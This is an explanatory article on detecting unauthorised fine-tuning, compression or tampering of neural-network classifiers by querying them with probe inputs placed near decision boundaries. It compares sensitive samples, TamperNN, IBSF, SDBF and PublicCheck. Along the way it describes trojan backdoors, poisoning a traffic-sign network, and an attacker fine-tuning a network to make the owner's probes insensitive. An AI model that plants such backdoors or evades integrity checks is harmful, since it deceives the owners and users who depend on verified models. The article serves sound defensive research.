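# Detecting unauthorised fine-tuning with inputs whose predicted class changes easily

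## What fine-tuning changes in a classifier, and what an owner can test from outside

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as pictures of road signs into "stop" and "speed limit". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and the company that trains one often gives it to somebody else to run, by uploading it to a cloud service or shipping it inside a device. Whoever holds the file can then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning is a routine way to adapt a network to a new task, but it can also plant hidden behaviour in a network or help a thief disguise a stolen one.

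An owner who suspects unauthorised fine-tuning but cannot inspect the model file can send inputs to the running network and check the predicted classes. The useful inputs are those that the owner's network only just assigns to one class over another, because a small change inside the network can change their predicted class. The original model is the network as its owner released it, the suspect model is the network under test, and a probe is an input the owner chooses to test it.

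Fine-tuning is one of several modifications that owners worry about. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes a face-recognition network that works normally until somebody wears a particular pair of glasses, which an attacker has trained it to recognise as a password. It also describes a cloud provider that secretly compresses a customer's network to save storage. Known techniques can make VGG-16, a standard image classifier, 49 times smaller while reducing its accuracy by only 0.33%. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) treats any change to the weights as an attack unless the network's creator or operator made it. The same probes can catch all of these modifications because they all change the weights.

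### Scores, boundary and margin

A classifier computes one score for each class and returns the class with the highest score as its label. The scores depend on the input and on the network's weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that training adjusts. A function called softmax usually turns the raw scores, or logits, into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the label.

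The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two or more classes tie for the highest score. The margin of an input is the gap between its highest and second-highest score, so it is zero on the boundary and small nearby. Fine-tuning adjusts the trained weights step by step to reduce the error on new data. This changes the scores and, in general, moves the boundary.

Take a classifier with two classes, A and B, whose inputs are pairs of numbers (x, y). Its score for A is w times x, where w is its only weight, and its score for B is y. With w = 1, the boundary is the line y = x. Suppose fine-tuning lowers w to 0.9, which tilts the boundary down to the line y = 0.9x. The classifier labels four inputs as follows before and after the change.

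| Input (x, y) | Scores for A and B at w = 1 | Label | Scores for A and B at w = 0.9 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = (1, 0.95) | 1 and 0.95 | A | 0.9 and 0.95 | B |
| L = (1, 0.2) | 1 and 0.2 | A | 0.9 and 0.2 | A |
| M = (0.95, 1) | 0.95 and 1 | B | 0.855 and 1 | B |
| N = (0, 0.05) | 0 and 0.05 | B | 0 and 0.05 | B |

K lies in the thin wedge between the old line and the new one, so its label flips. L had a margin of 0.8, which was more than enough to keep its label. M had the same margin as K, 0.05, but was on the other side of the old line, and the line moved away from it. N also had a margin of 0.05, but its scores did not change because w is multiplied by x, which is zero for N.

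So a small margin makes a flip easy but does not guarantee one. The modification has to shift the gap between the two leading scores by more than the margin, in favour of the runner-up. For a real network, He and colleagues estimate this shift with a first-order expansion. If the weights change by a small amount Δw, the output for each class changes by roughly its gradient with respect to the weights, multiplied by Δw. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to each weight, and it differs from input to input. N is a small example of an effect they observed in full-size networks. When a neuron outputs zero on an input, small changes to its outgoing weights do not change the answer, so that input cannot reveal them.

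Le Merrer and Trédan show the same movement with a network of three hidden layers that separates dots of two colours. They changed only the first layer's weights, by 0.1, and the boundary moved far enough to put some dots on the wrong side.

### Reading the file, or only sending queries

An owner who can read the deployed file needs no probes. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the hash of the deployed file equals the hash of the original, the weights are the same; if not, comparing the weights directly shows where they differ. The file can also help establish where a network came from, but an ordinary hash can't be used for this because even slight fine-tuning changes it completely. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) describes a hash that stays similar after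 fine-tuning or pruning, so the owner can search for modified copies and locate the tampering.

All of this fails when the owner can't access the file. A cloud provider could report a hash, but He and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can show the customer the original file while serving a different one. A network locked inside a device poses much the same problem. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) offers a partial solution, using cryptographic proofs that a deployed network differs from a trusted one only within agreed limits, without disclosing the weights. But the party that did the fine-tuning has to cooperate, and someone who did it without permission has little reason to.

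The owner must therefore rely on queries, which often return very little information. Le Merrer and Trédan assume label-only access, meaning the owner sees the predicted class but no scores. They assume this because security researchers advise services to withhold the scores, which attackers can use to copy the network.

Sending the network a large set of ordinary test images and comparing the labels can be expensive, because hosts typically charge for each query. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) rejects sending a whole training set for this reason. Ordinary images also seldom change class. One published attack reduced a face-recognition network's accuracy on the original test data by an average of 2.35%, so most test images would not reveal the attack.

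Some modifications cannot be detected by queries. Le Merrer and Trédan define two networks as distinguishable by their labels only if they give different labels to at least one input. For example, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the file and its hash but not the network's answer to any input. An owner would probably have little reason to object to such a change.

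### Is it unchanged, and is it mine?

An owner can test a suspect model for integrity or for lineage. An integrity test checks whether the suspect is still exactly the original, which a customer wants to know about a network in somebody else's cloud. A lineage test checks whether somebody made the suspect from the original, which matters to a company that sees a rival's service behaving suspiciously like its own.

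Researchers ask nearly the same lineage question about language models, which generate text instead of picking a class. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether one model derives from another through light customisation such as fine-tuning. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) also counts quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, as derivation, and contrasts both with independent training from scratch. *Stemma* (2026) treats two models as related if they are identical or linked by derivation, so the unmodified original also passes a lineage test.

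Suppose the owner has 100 probes with small margins and has recorded the original's label on each. The matching rate is the share of probes on which the suspect gives the recorded label. If the suspect is the original, all 100 should match. If it is a fine-tuned copy, some should match and others should flip, because its boundary has moved slightly. If it is an unrelated network, few should match, because networks trained separately place their boundaries differently. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) notes that this holds even when they learned from the same dataset.

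These are expectations, and the one for fine-tuned copies is the least firm, because it depends on how much the fine-tuning changed and where the owner put the probes. In *IPGuard*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2019) avoid points exactly on the boundary, because a copy would not reliably keep their labels. They also avoid points far from it, such as a clear photograph of a cat, because unrelated networks agree on those too. They tested probes at a distance in between, using a standard set of small images in ten classes. Copies that had been gently fine-tuned on the original training data matched the original on all 100 probes, while networks with the same architecture but different starting weights matched on at most 9. That is an excellent result for a lineage test, which needs probes that keep their labels after fine-tuning but flip on everybody else's network. The same 100 probes would have failed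 completely as an integrity test, which needs probes that the slightest fine-tuning will flip, because none of them flipped.

The two tests also go wrong in different ways. An integrity test reports a modification after a single flip. Le Merrer and Trédan observe that this cannot cause a false alarm if the original always gives the same answer to the same input. Tiny numerical differences between machines can break that condition, however. A lineage test can raise false alarms even when the condition holds, because the owner has to choose a matching rate above which to call the suspect a copy. With a poorly chosen rate, the owner may accuse an innocent developer or miss a stolen copy. To compare lineage tests without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated network. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing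 and 1 for perfect separation.

A flipped label on a probe shows that the suspect differs from the original, provided the original answers consistently. It doesn't show that the suspect was derived from the original, because an unrelated network would be even more likely to flip the probe. Suppose a probe keeps its label with probability 0.9 on a fine-tuned copy and 0.1 on an unrelated network. A flip is then nine times as likely on an unrelated network as on a fine-tuned copy, and a match is nine times as likely on the copy. If the probes are independent, nine matches and one flip favour the copy by nine to the eighth power, or about 43 million to one. An owner who wants to claim that the suspect is a fine-tuned copy therefore needs a flip to rule out the original and many matches to rule out an unrelated network. Even then, the labels can't show whether the fine-tuning was authorised, and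 He et al. concede that their test cannot tell a malicious change from a harmless update.

### How many probes it takes

For the integrity test, the number of probes follows from a short calculation. Let p be the flip rate, the chance that any one probe flips under a given modification. A single probe misses the modification with probability 1 − p. If the probes flip independently of each other, all s of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^s, so at least one catches it with probability

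1 − (1 − p)^s.

To reach a confidence c, the owner needs (1 − p)^s to be at most 1 − c. Taking logarithms gives s log(1 − p) ≤ log(1 − c). Since log(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

s ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number.

For 99% confidence and p = 0.5, the ratio is 6.64, so the owner needs 7 probes. For p = 0.01, it is 458.2, so the owner needs 459. Le Merrer and Trédan, who give the formula, print 6 and 458, but six probes at p = 0.5 reach only 98.4% confidence. At small flip rates, the number is close to 4.6 divided by p, so halving the flip rate doubles the number of probes needed. Much of the research therefore aims to find probes that flip more often.

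If 100 probes all match, the owner can be fairly sure that nobody has made a modification with a flip rate of 4.5% or more, because by the formula such a modification would have had a 99% chance of causing at least one flip. A modification with a lower flip rate could easily have gone undetected.

All of these figures assume that probes flip independently, which may not hold, as the toy classifier shows. Suppose fine-tuning is equally likely to lower w to 0.9 or raise it to 1.1. K flips only when w falls and M only when it rises, so each has a flip rate of 0.5, and by the formula two such probes should catch 75% of modifications. If the owner pairs K with a nearly identical probe, (1, 0.96), both flip or neither does, so the pair catches 50%, the same as K alone. If the owner pairs K with M instead, one of them always flips, so the pair catches every modification.

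Probes that react to the same shift of the boundary act like one probe sent several times, so the formula overstates the chance of detection, and an owner who relies on it sends too few different probes. The formula is correct for one fixed modification and probes drawn at random from a large pool, with p equal to the share of the pool that flips. But the owner does not know which modification to expect, and an average flip rate hides the differences between modifications. If half of the likely modifications flip 90% of the pool and the other half flip 10%, the average flip rate is 0.5, and the formula gives 99% confidence for 7 probes. The actual detection rate is about 76%, because nearly half of the subtler modifications flip none of the seven probes.

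The formula can also underestimate detection when the probes are chosen as a group. He and colleagues pick each new probe to activate as many as possible of the neurons that the earlier ones left inactive. In a test on a network whose weights they had compressed from 32 bits to 8, one probe detected the change in 50.29% of trials and two detected it in 84.68%, where the formula predicts 75.3%. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, use varied source images instead, arguing that probes made from different images are unlikely to lie near the same part of the boundary. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, add a procedure for spreading the probes over the boundary.

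## The first tests with easily changed inputs, 2018 and 2019

A label flips when a modification shifts the gap between the two leading scores by more than the margin. An owner can therefore look for inputs on which the shift will be large or the margin is small. The two earliest tests each used one of these approaches. In August 2018 He and colleagues posted VerIDeep, which searches for inputs whose outputs change strongly when the weights change. Later researchers cite the June 2019 version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, in which He, Zhang and Lee renamed the method and extended the experiments. In March 2019 Le Merrer and Trédan posted TamperNN, which searches for inputs near the decision boundary.

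The earlier toy classifier, in which class A scores w times x and class B scores y, shows what each search can miss. The table gives how much A's score changes with w, the margin at w = 1, and the effect of lowering w to 0.9 or raising it to 1.1.

| Input (x, y) | Change in A's score per unit of w | Margin | w falls to 0.9 | w rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = (1, 0.95) | 1 | 0.05 | flips | stays |
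| L = (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.8 | stays | stays |
| M = (0.95, 1) | 0.95 | 0.05 | stays | flips |
| N = (0, 0.05) | 0 | 0.05 | stays | stays |

Searching only for a strong response rates L as highly as K, but L's margin is far too wide for either change to flip L. Searching only for a small margin rates N as highly as K, but no change to w can flip N.

### Sensitive samples: searching for a strong response

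Write f_i(W, x) for the network's output for class i on input x, where W is the set of weights under consideration. A small weight change Δw shifts that output by roughly its gradient times Δw, but the owner doesn't know Δw in advance, so He and colleagues leave it out and measure the size of the gradients instead. Their sensitivity score adds up the squared lengths over all the outputs:

S(x) = Σ_i ‖∂f_i(W, x)/∂W‖².

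They treat this as proportional to the squared shift. That is true on average if Δw is equally likely to point in any direction, but it can be badly wrong for a particular change. Suppose a network has two weights and an output's gradient is (3, 0). A change of (0, 1) doesn't move that output, even though the gradient contributes 9 to the score. Fine-tuning moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on the new data, so the average over random directions is only a guide to the actual shift.

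The search for a probe starts from an ordinary image and works as follows.

1. Compute S for the current image, and how S would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises S.
3. Clip any pixel that has left the valid range, 0 to 255.
4. Repeat until the image differs from the starting image by more than a set limit, or until 1,000 steps have passed.

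This method is projected gradient ascent, with the clipping as the projection. The owner needs the original model's weights to make a probe, but afterwards only has to send the image and compare the answer. Making one probe took 3.2 seconds on a graphics card of the time. The limit on the difference keeps the probe looking natural, so that a dishonest provider can't easily spot it and treat it differently. The limit also reduces sensitivity somewhat. In a run without it, S kept rising for thousands of steps while the picture became visibly distorted.

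In the experiments, W contained only the weights of the last layer. He and colleagues argue that every attack they knew of changes that layer, and that the output is most sensitive to it. This choice also makes it easier to work out which images the search favours. Let h be the list of numbers output by the last hidden layer. The raw score of class i is then w_i · h + b_i, where w_i holds the weights for that class and b_i is a constant called the bias. If the outputs f_i were these raw scores, S would equal the number of classes times (‖h‖² + 1), and the search would favour images with a large ‖h‖, regardless of their margin.

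He and colleagues write the network with softmax as its final step, however, and this changes the result. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p,

S = 4p²(1 − p)² (‖h‖² + 1).

The first factor is largest when the two classes tie. It equals 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0004 at p = 0.99, so with softmax the search also tends to move towards the boundary, although the objective doesn't explicitly include it. The second factor is less useful because it can also make S high without making the label easier to flip. If every number in h doubles, the shift in the score gap doubles, but so does the gap itself (ignoring the biases).

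### Choosing a few probes that cover many neurons

To cover the neurons that a single probe leaves inactive, He and colleagues generate 500 candidate probes and record which neurons each one activates. They then repeatedly add the candidate that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In their illustration, the first probe has been chosen and three candidates would add 4, 8 and 3 new neurons, so they add the second candidate. This greedy procedure doesn't guarantee the best possible set, but finding that set exactly would take too long.

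In one example on a face-recognition network, ten probes chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons. The other 800 were inactive on all ten, so the probes would have missed a small change confined to those neurons' outgoing weights.

The first few probes provide most of the benefit. He and colleagues tested pairs of probes on a traffic-sign network that an attacker had altered. Two sensitive samples chosen for coverage detected the change in more than 99.9% of trials, compared with 92.9% for two picked at random from the pool and 10.6% for two ordinary images. With more than five probes, random selection did as well as selection for coverage.

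### What the sensitive samples detected

The 2019 experiments covered four modifications. The first was a trojan attack, which planted the hidden glasses password in a face-recognition network by retraining selected neurons. The second and third poisoned a traffic-sign network by fine-tuning it on deliberately misleading examples. One made it misread stop signs as any other sign, and the other made it read them as a speed limit of 100 km/h. The fourth stored the weights of a small image classifier in 8 bits instead of 32. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the owner missed the modification because every probe kept its label.

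| Modification | 1 probe | 2 probes | 3 probes | 8 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in the face network | 5.93 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stop sign read as any other sign | 12.26 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Stop sign read as "100 km/h" | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 48.93 | 15.56 | 4.72 | 0.04 |

The compression was the hardest change to detect, probably because rounding moves each weight only slightly and doesn't push the answers in any particular direction. The first three changes all involved further training on new data, and three probes were enough to detect each one.

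He and colleagues also counted how many ordinary test images an owner would need to detect the same changes. To keep the chance of a miss at 1%, the owner needed 21 ordinary images for the trojan, 83 and 77 for the two poisoned networks, and 126 for the compressed one. With sensitive samples, the owner needed 2 for each of the first three and 8 for the compressed network. The largest reduction, 103-fold, was at a miss rate of one in a hundred million, where 3 sensitive samples replaced 309 ordinary images.

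These counts also show how large the modifications were. By the query-number formula, needing 21 images for a 1% miss rate means that the trojan changed the label of about a fifth of ordinary images. The poisoned networks changed between 5% and 6%, and the compressed one nearly 4%. A change to a fifth of all answers would have been easy to catch without special probes. He and colleagues describe one attack set-up per row and average over up to a hundred million repetitions of the experiment. Their tiny miss rates are therefore precise estimates of how often a random draw of probes misses that one attack, but they are little evidence of how the method would do against a different trojan or a gentler fine-tuning.

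In one further experiment, he and his colleagues varied the modification. They added random noise to a randomly chosen share of the weights in a single-layer network that recognises 40 faces. When they altered 1% of the weights, the probes detected the change more than 95% of the time. But the noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is large for a typical trained weight, so this experiment also tested coarse changes.

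They also considered an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker can generate sensitive samples from the original network and fine-tune the altered one on them, hoping to make the owner's probes insensitive. He and colleagues report that, with one probe, the miss rate instead fell from 12.26% to 4.82% for the first poisoned network and from 2.20% to 0.02% for the second. The extra fine-tuning moved the weights further from the original, and the owner's probes, which came from different images, were sensitive to that change too.

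### When the service reveals more than one label

All of these figures assume that the service returns only the top label. A service that returns more gives the owner more to compare, and how much this helps depends heavily on what it returns. One probe failed to detect the trojan 5.93% of the time with the top label alone. Adding that label's probability to two decimal places cut the miss rate to 0.43%, and a list of the top three classes cut it to zero.

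The list of three was also the most useful output for the other modifications. He and colleagues measured these detection rates with a single probe:

| Output the owner sees | Stop sign read as any other sign | Weights stored in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Top label | 87.68% | 50.29% |
| All probabilities, two decimals | 88.76% | 71.21% |
| Top three labels | 100% | 100% |

The names of the top three classes reveal more than a full set of probabilities because the probabilities are rounded. When a network gives nearly all the probability to one class, the others appear as 0.00 before and after the modification. Their order can still change, and a list of the top three shows it. The owner can therefore check several close rankings at once, instead of only which class comes first.

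One result from the same experiments doesn't fit this pattern. With two probes on the compressed network, the top label alone gave 84.68% detection, while the top probability to two decimals gave 69.92%. Comparing the probability as well as the label can't lower detection on the same probes, so the second test must have compared the probability without the label or used different probes.

### A re-test on newer networks

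In *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (November 2026), Hoque, Riya and colleagues tried sensitive samples on three more recent network designs, each trained separately on three image collections. They made 30 modified versions of each of the nine networks and measured how often the predicted labels of 500 sensitive samples and 500 ordinary images changed.

| Modification | Sensitive samples that flipped | Ordinary images that flipped |
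|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.01% | 0.24% |
| Making one chosen image change class | 18.88% | 0.86% |
| Planting a backdoor by fine-tuning the whole network | 30.61% | 6.44% |
| Flipping up to five bits in the stored weights | 0.03% | 2.33% |
| Storing weights in 4 to 8 bits | 18.76% | 21.09% |
| Setting the smallest weights to zero | 9.68% | 11.61% |
| Average | 12.99% | 7.09% |

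The sensitive samples did much better than ordinary images on two modifications and worse on the other four. They did worst at detecting fine-tuning of the last layer alone, which matters most to an owner worried about light fine-tuning. Although the objective measures the response to last-layer weights, fine-tuning those weights changed the predicted class of only about one sensitive sample in ten thousand. At that rate, an owner would need tens of thousands of sensitive samples for 99% confidence, compared with about 1,900 ordinary images.

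Hoque and colleagues kept the fine-tuning unusually gentle, using a very small step size and stopping as soon as one monitored prediction changed, or after 5,000 steps. This is closer to the smallest detectable change than to what a developer would do to adapt a network to a new task. But ordinary images changed predicted class 24 times as often under the same fine-tuning, so its gentleness can't fully explain the result.

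The objective itself may be part of the explanation. Hoque and colleagues adapted code that He had released, and describe its objective as the response of an aggregate of log-probabilities over a fixed group of classes. A log-probability can keep responding strongly to the weights even when the network gives almost all the probability to one class. This version of the search therefore lacks the factor that would move it towards a tie, and it can end up with images like L in the toy example, which respond strongly but have too wide a margin to flip. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

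Bai and colleagues credited sensitive samples in 2024 with starting this line of research, but reported that probes placed at the decision boundary outperformed sensitive samples. In 2025, Bai and colleagues wrote that boundary-based methods in general were clearly better at detection.

### TamperNN: four ways to get close to the boundary

Le Merrer and Trédan worked with the decision boundary from the start. They compared four ways of choosing probes, and the differences between them show how much effort it takes to find inputs with a small margin.

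The simplest way to choose probes is to pick test images at random. This needs no access to the weights and serves as the baseline. Training makes a network separate its classes clearly, so most test images have wide margins and make poor probes.

Another method is to generate images whose pixels are black or white at random. These images belong to no class, and the network hasn't been trained to place them firmly in one. The owner can make them without data or weights. But they may not lie near a boundary, because a network can assign almost every noise image to the same class by a wide margin.

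The third way is to jitter the weights. The owner copies the original network, adds a little random noise to the copy's weights, and runs a large set of test images through both networks. The images that get different labels become the probes. In the toy classifier, jittering w down to 0.9 would select K, and jittering it up to 1.1 would select M. Neither change would select L, whose margin is too wide, and no change to w would select N, whose margin is small but whose scores don't depend on w. Jittering therefore tests an image's margin and its response to weight changes together.

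However, the owner needs many images to choose from. The standard test set for the handwritten digits that Le Merrer and Trédan used has 10,000 images, so a jitter that flips 1% of them supplies 100 probes. A gentler jitter would select images closer to the boundary, but fewer of them. Each jitter also moves the boundary in only one direction at any given place. In the toy example, an owner who only jittered w downwards would collect probes like K and miss every modification that raises w.

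The last method makes probes instead of finding them. It uses adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network change its answer. Attackers usually push an image well past the boundary so that the wrong answer is stable. Le Merrer and Trédan instead wanted the smallest alteration that still changes the label, which leaves the image just past the boundary. The owner records the new label, even though it is wrong, as the original network's answer. If a modification to the network moves the boundary past the image, the label changes. Any starting image can yield a probe, so this method doesn't need a large pool. However, it doesn't check how the output responds to changes in the weights, so it can produce probes like N.

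### Tests on handwritten digits and faces

The main experiments used three types of neural network and MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of the digits 0 to 9. Le Merrer and Trédan tested their probes against five attacks on these networks: fine-tuning, trojans, quantisation, compression and watermarking, in which somebody trains a hidden ownership mark into a network.

MNIST is an easy task with small networks, so Le Merrer and Trédan also tested the method on five large networks (VGG16, VGG19, ResNet, MobileNet and DenseNet) with a standard face-photograph dataset. They concluded that efficient detection is possible at this scale too.

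### Modifications that probes miss

A modification can change the network's accuracy on the test set without changing the predicted label of any probe. If accuracy changes, at least one test image must have gone from correctly to incorrectly classified, or the reverse. That image would expose the modification, but it isn't among the probes. If one test image in 10,000 changes label, a random selection of 100 has a 1% chance of including it.

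Accuracy can stay the same even when the predicted labels change, because the model may start classifying one image correctly and another incorrectly. An owner should therefore compare the labels as well as the accuracy.

An owner may also find no difference on any available input, even though the weights differ. The owner can't determine by testing a limited set of inputs whether some untried input would get a different label.

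*Not all solutions are created equal*, a 2026 analysis of how different weights can produce the same behaviour, gives examples of both. It starts with changes that have no effect on any output. Besides reordering the neurons in a layer, somebody can rescale them. Many networks use rectified linear units, neurons that output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, so halving its outgoing weights as well leaves the next layer's input unchanged. Somebody can also duplicate a neuron and split its outgoing weights between the two copies, or add a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. All these changes alter the file, but no query can detect them.

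Other changes affect the output for some inputs but not others. If a corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every digit image, the weights attached to that pixel are always multiplied by zero. Somebody could change those weights, and an owner with only digit images would see no difference. In a random black-and-white image, that pixel would be white half the time, which could reveal the change. Random images, the least natural of the four TamperNN probes, may therefore be the most useful for detecting this kind of modification.

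An owner who sees only labels will miss some further changes. Suppose somebody doubles all the weights and biases of the last layer. Every raw score doubles, so the order of the classes and every label stay the same, but the probabilities change. If two classes had raw scores of 1 and 0.95, the higher-scoring class's probability would rise from 51.2% to 52.5%, and an owner who could see probabilities to two decimals would notice. The change makes no difference to somebody who reads only the label, but it could matter in a system that passes cases to a human when the probability is low.

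The undetected change with the worst consequences would be a perfect trojan, which, as He and colleagues point out, gives a wrong answer only when its trigger is present. Any input containing the trigger would expose such a network, but the owner doesn't know what the trigger is, and probes near the boundary would all keep their labels. The sensitive samples did catch a trojan, because the retraining that planted it also changed the answers to other inputs. An attacker who changes fewer of those answers leaves the owner with fewer probes that flip.

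## Inputs placed where several classes meet (IBSF and SDBF)

The adversarial probes in TamperNN lie near the boundary between two classes, so only one other class scores close to the recorded one. If a modification happens to lower that other class's score, the label stays the same. When ten classes nearly tie on an image, the label stays the same only if the recorded class still scores higher than the other nine after the modification.

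Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting (IBSF), which Bai and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, moves an ordinary image to a point where a chosen number of classes nearly tie. Steep-Decision-Boundary Fingerprinting (SDBF), which an overlapping team presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, also searches for near-ties, but gives priority to those where changing the weights shifts the scores a lot. Both are integrity tests that need only the top label. From here on, K is the number of tied classes, not the toy input called K earlier.

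### IBSF: sharing the probability among K classes

Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. If class i has probability y_i, the Shannon entropy is −Σ y_i log y_i. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. IBSF uses only part of this sum. The owner picks a set C of K classes, by default the K most probable ones for the starting image, and searches for a nearby image that maximises the partial entropy

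H_C(x) = −Σ_{i in C} y_i log y_i.

As with sensitive samples, the owner searches by projected gradient ascent and limits how much the image can change. The owner then records the original model's label for the final image.

With three or more chosen classes, the partial entropy is highest when they share all the probability equally, so the target for K = 4 is 25% each. With K = 2, the optimum is slightly different because each term −y log y peaks at y = 1/e, or about 0.368. The two chosen classes then get 36.8% each and the remaining classes share 26.4%, so a third class can be close behind.

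IBSF is also much faster than the sensitive-sample search. That search maximises the size of a gradient, so each step has to differentiate a derivative, whereas IBSF needs only first derivatives of the output. Bai and colleagues timed both on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a ResNet-50 network, one IBSF probe took 3.9 seconds to generate and one sensitive sample took 141. With a much larger network of 306.5 million weights, the times were 8.4 and 193 seconds.

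If the owner of a ten-class network sets K = 10 for every probe, all the probes lie where the same ten classes meet. A smaller K allows more variety. With K = 4, for example, there are 210 possible combinations of classes. Bai and colleagues argue that this variety helps against an attacker who has obtained some probes. They simulated an attacker who had 1,000 IBSF probes and trained the altered network until it gave those probes their original labels. Probes that the owner had made separately still detected the alteration, at rates only about 10% lower than without this extra training.

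### What the IBSF proof establishes

Bai and colleagues support the method with a proof that sensitivity rises with K. They define the sensitivity of an image as the expected cross-entropy between the network's outputs before and after a modification. If Δy_i is the change in the probability of class i, then

S(x) = E[−Σ_i (y_i + Δy_i) log y_i].

They assume that a modification is equally likely to shift the local boundary in any direction, and infer that the average change in each probability is zero. The Δy_i terms then drop out, leaving the entropy of the original output. When K classes tie exactly, this entropy is log K, so it is highest when all the classes tie.

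The algebra is right, but S does not measure change. In an unmodified network, every Δy_i is zero, yet S still equals log K (0.69 for a two-way tie, using natural logarithms) because the formula no longer contains the size of the modification. The proof therefore shows where entropy peaks, but showing that labels flip there takes a further argument.

An image can have high entropy and still have a label that is hard to flip. Suppose a network with ten classes gives 20% to one class and about 8.9% to each of the other nine. The entropy is 2.26, more than three times that of an even split between two classes. But the leading class has a raw score 0.81 above all the others, so a modification that moves each raw score by at most 0.4 cannot flip the label. A modification of that size could easily flip the label of an image with an even split between two classes.

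A different measure repairs much of the proof. The Kullback–Leibler divergence subtracts the entropy of the new output from the cross-entropy, so it is zero when the output hasn't changed. Suppose K classes tie exactly, the others have negligible probability, and the modification shifts the K raw scores by small independent amounts with mean zero and variance σ². Softmax then changes each probability by roughly 1/K times the difference between that score's shift and the average shift. The expected divergence works out at about

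(σ²/2)(1 − 1/K).

This rises with K, from 0.25σ² at K = 2 to 0.45σ² at K = 10, but it cannot exceed 0.5σ², whereas log K grows without limit. Tying more classes helps, but most of the benefit comes from the first few.

The SDBF team also seems to have considered the question unsettled. Three of its six members had published the IBSF proof, but a year later Bai and colleagues wrote in a conference abstract for SDBF that boundary-based methods lacked a theoretical explanation of why points near the boundary are more sensitive.

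### The chance that the recorded class stays on top

A simpler argument deals with the labels directly. Suppose that K scores tie exactly and that all other classes are too far behind to matter. Suppose also that the modification shifts the K scores in an exchangeable way, meaning that the same set of shifts is equally likely to fall on the classes in any order. Each of the K classes then has the same chance of finishing on top. The recorded class keeps its place with probability 1/K, so the flip rate is

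p = 1 − 1/K.

For example, three classes might all have a raw score of 5, and fine-tuning might shift them by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2 in some order. The recorded class gets the +0.3 in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, another class scores highest and the prediction changes, so the flip rate is two thirds.

The formula gives a flip rate of 50% for K = 2, 75% for K = 4 and 90% for K = 10. If the probes flip independently, an owner who wants 99% confidence needs 7, 4 and 2 probes respectively. Raising K from 10 to 500 would raise the flip rate by less than ten percentage points.

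This formula does not include the size of the shifts, so at an exact tie, very gentle fine-tuning would flip the label as often as a drastic change. But a real probe only comes close to a tie, and its flip rate depends heavily on how close. Suppose K = 2, the probe has a small remaining margin m, and the modification shifts the gap between the two scores by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. The flip rate falls from 50% at an exact tie to 16% when m equals s and 2% when m is twice s.

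### SDBF: a near-tie at high scores

An owner can compensate for a remaining margin by choosing images on which a modification shifts the scores further. SDBF looks for such images by working with the raw scores of the K leading classes, z_1 to z_K. As Hoque and colleagues describe it, the search minimises

variance(z_1, …, z_K) − λ‖(z_1, …, z_K)‖.

The variance is zero when the K scores are equal, so the first term favours equal scores. The second term favours large scores, and λ sets the balance between the two. The two aims are compatible because adding the same number to every raw score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the scores can all rise and stay equal.

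For the same reason, large scores are not useful in themselves. Adding 10 to every raw score through a constant in the last layer makes no label easier to flip. The benefit probably comes from h, the output of the last hidden layer. An image usually needs a large h to reach a large score, and a large h also magnifies the effect of changing the last layer's weights. Sensitive samples also favour a large h, but their margin can grow with it, whereas SDBF keeps the margin near zero while the shift grows.

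Two inputs with the same margin can respond differently to the same change in a weight. The toy classifier scores class A as w times x and class B as y. When w = 1, the inputs (1, 0.85) and (2, 1.85) both have a margin of 0.15 in favour of A. If w falls to 0.9, the scores on (1, 0.85) become 0.9 and 0.85, so the label stays A. On (2, 1.85), A's score falls twice as far, to 1.8, which is below B's 1.85, so the label flips to B.

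Working with raw scores also keeps SDBF fast. Maximising the response to the weights directly would require second derivatives and, in the usual software, would stop the owner from making a batch of probes in parallel.

### PublicCheck and MiSentry

The two teams behind IBSF and SDBF compared their methods with sensitive samples and with PublicCheck, and the SDBF team added MiSentry.

Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *PublicCheck*, make probes without reading the original model's weights. They train an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code and rebuilds the image from it. They look for the smallest change to the code that makes the original model label the rebuilt image differently. They then make small random changes around that point to get images on both sides of the boundary between two classes. They keep the images that look enough like real ones of the same class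 and record the labels the original model gives them.

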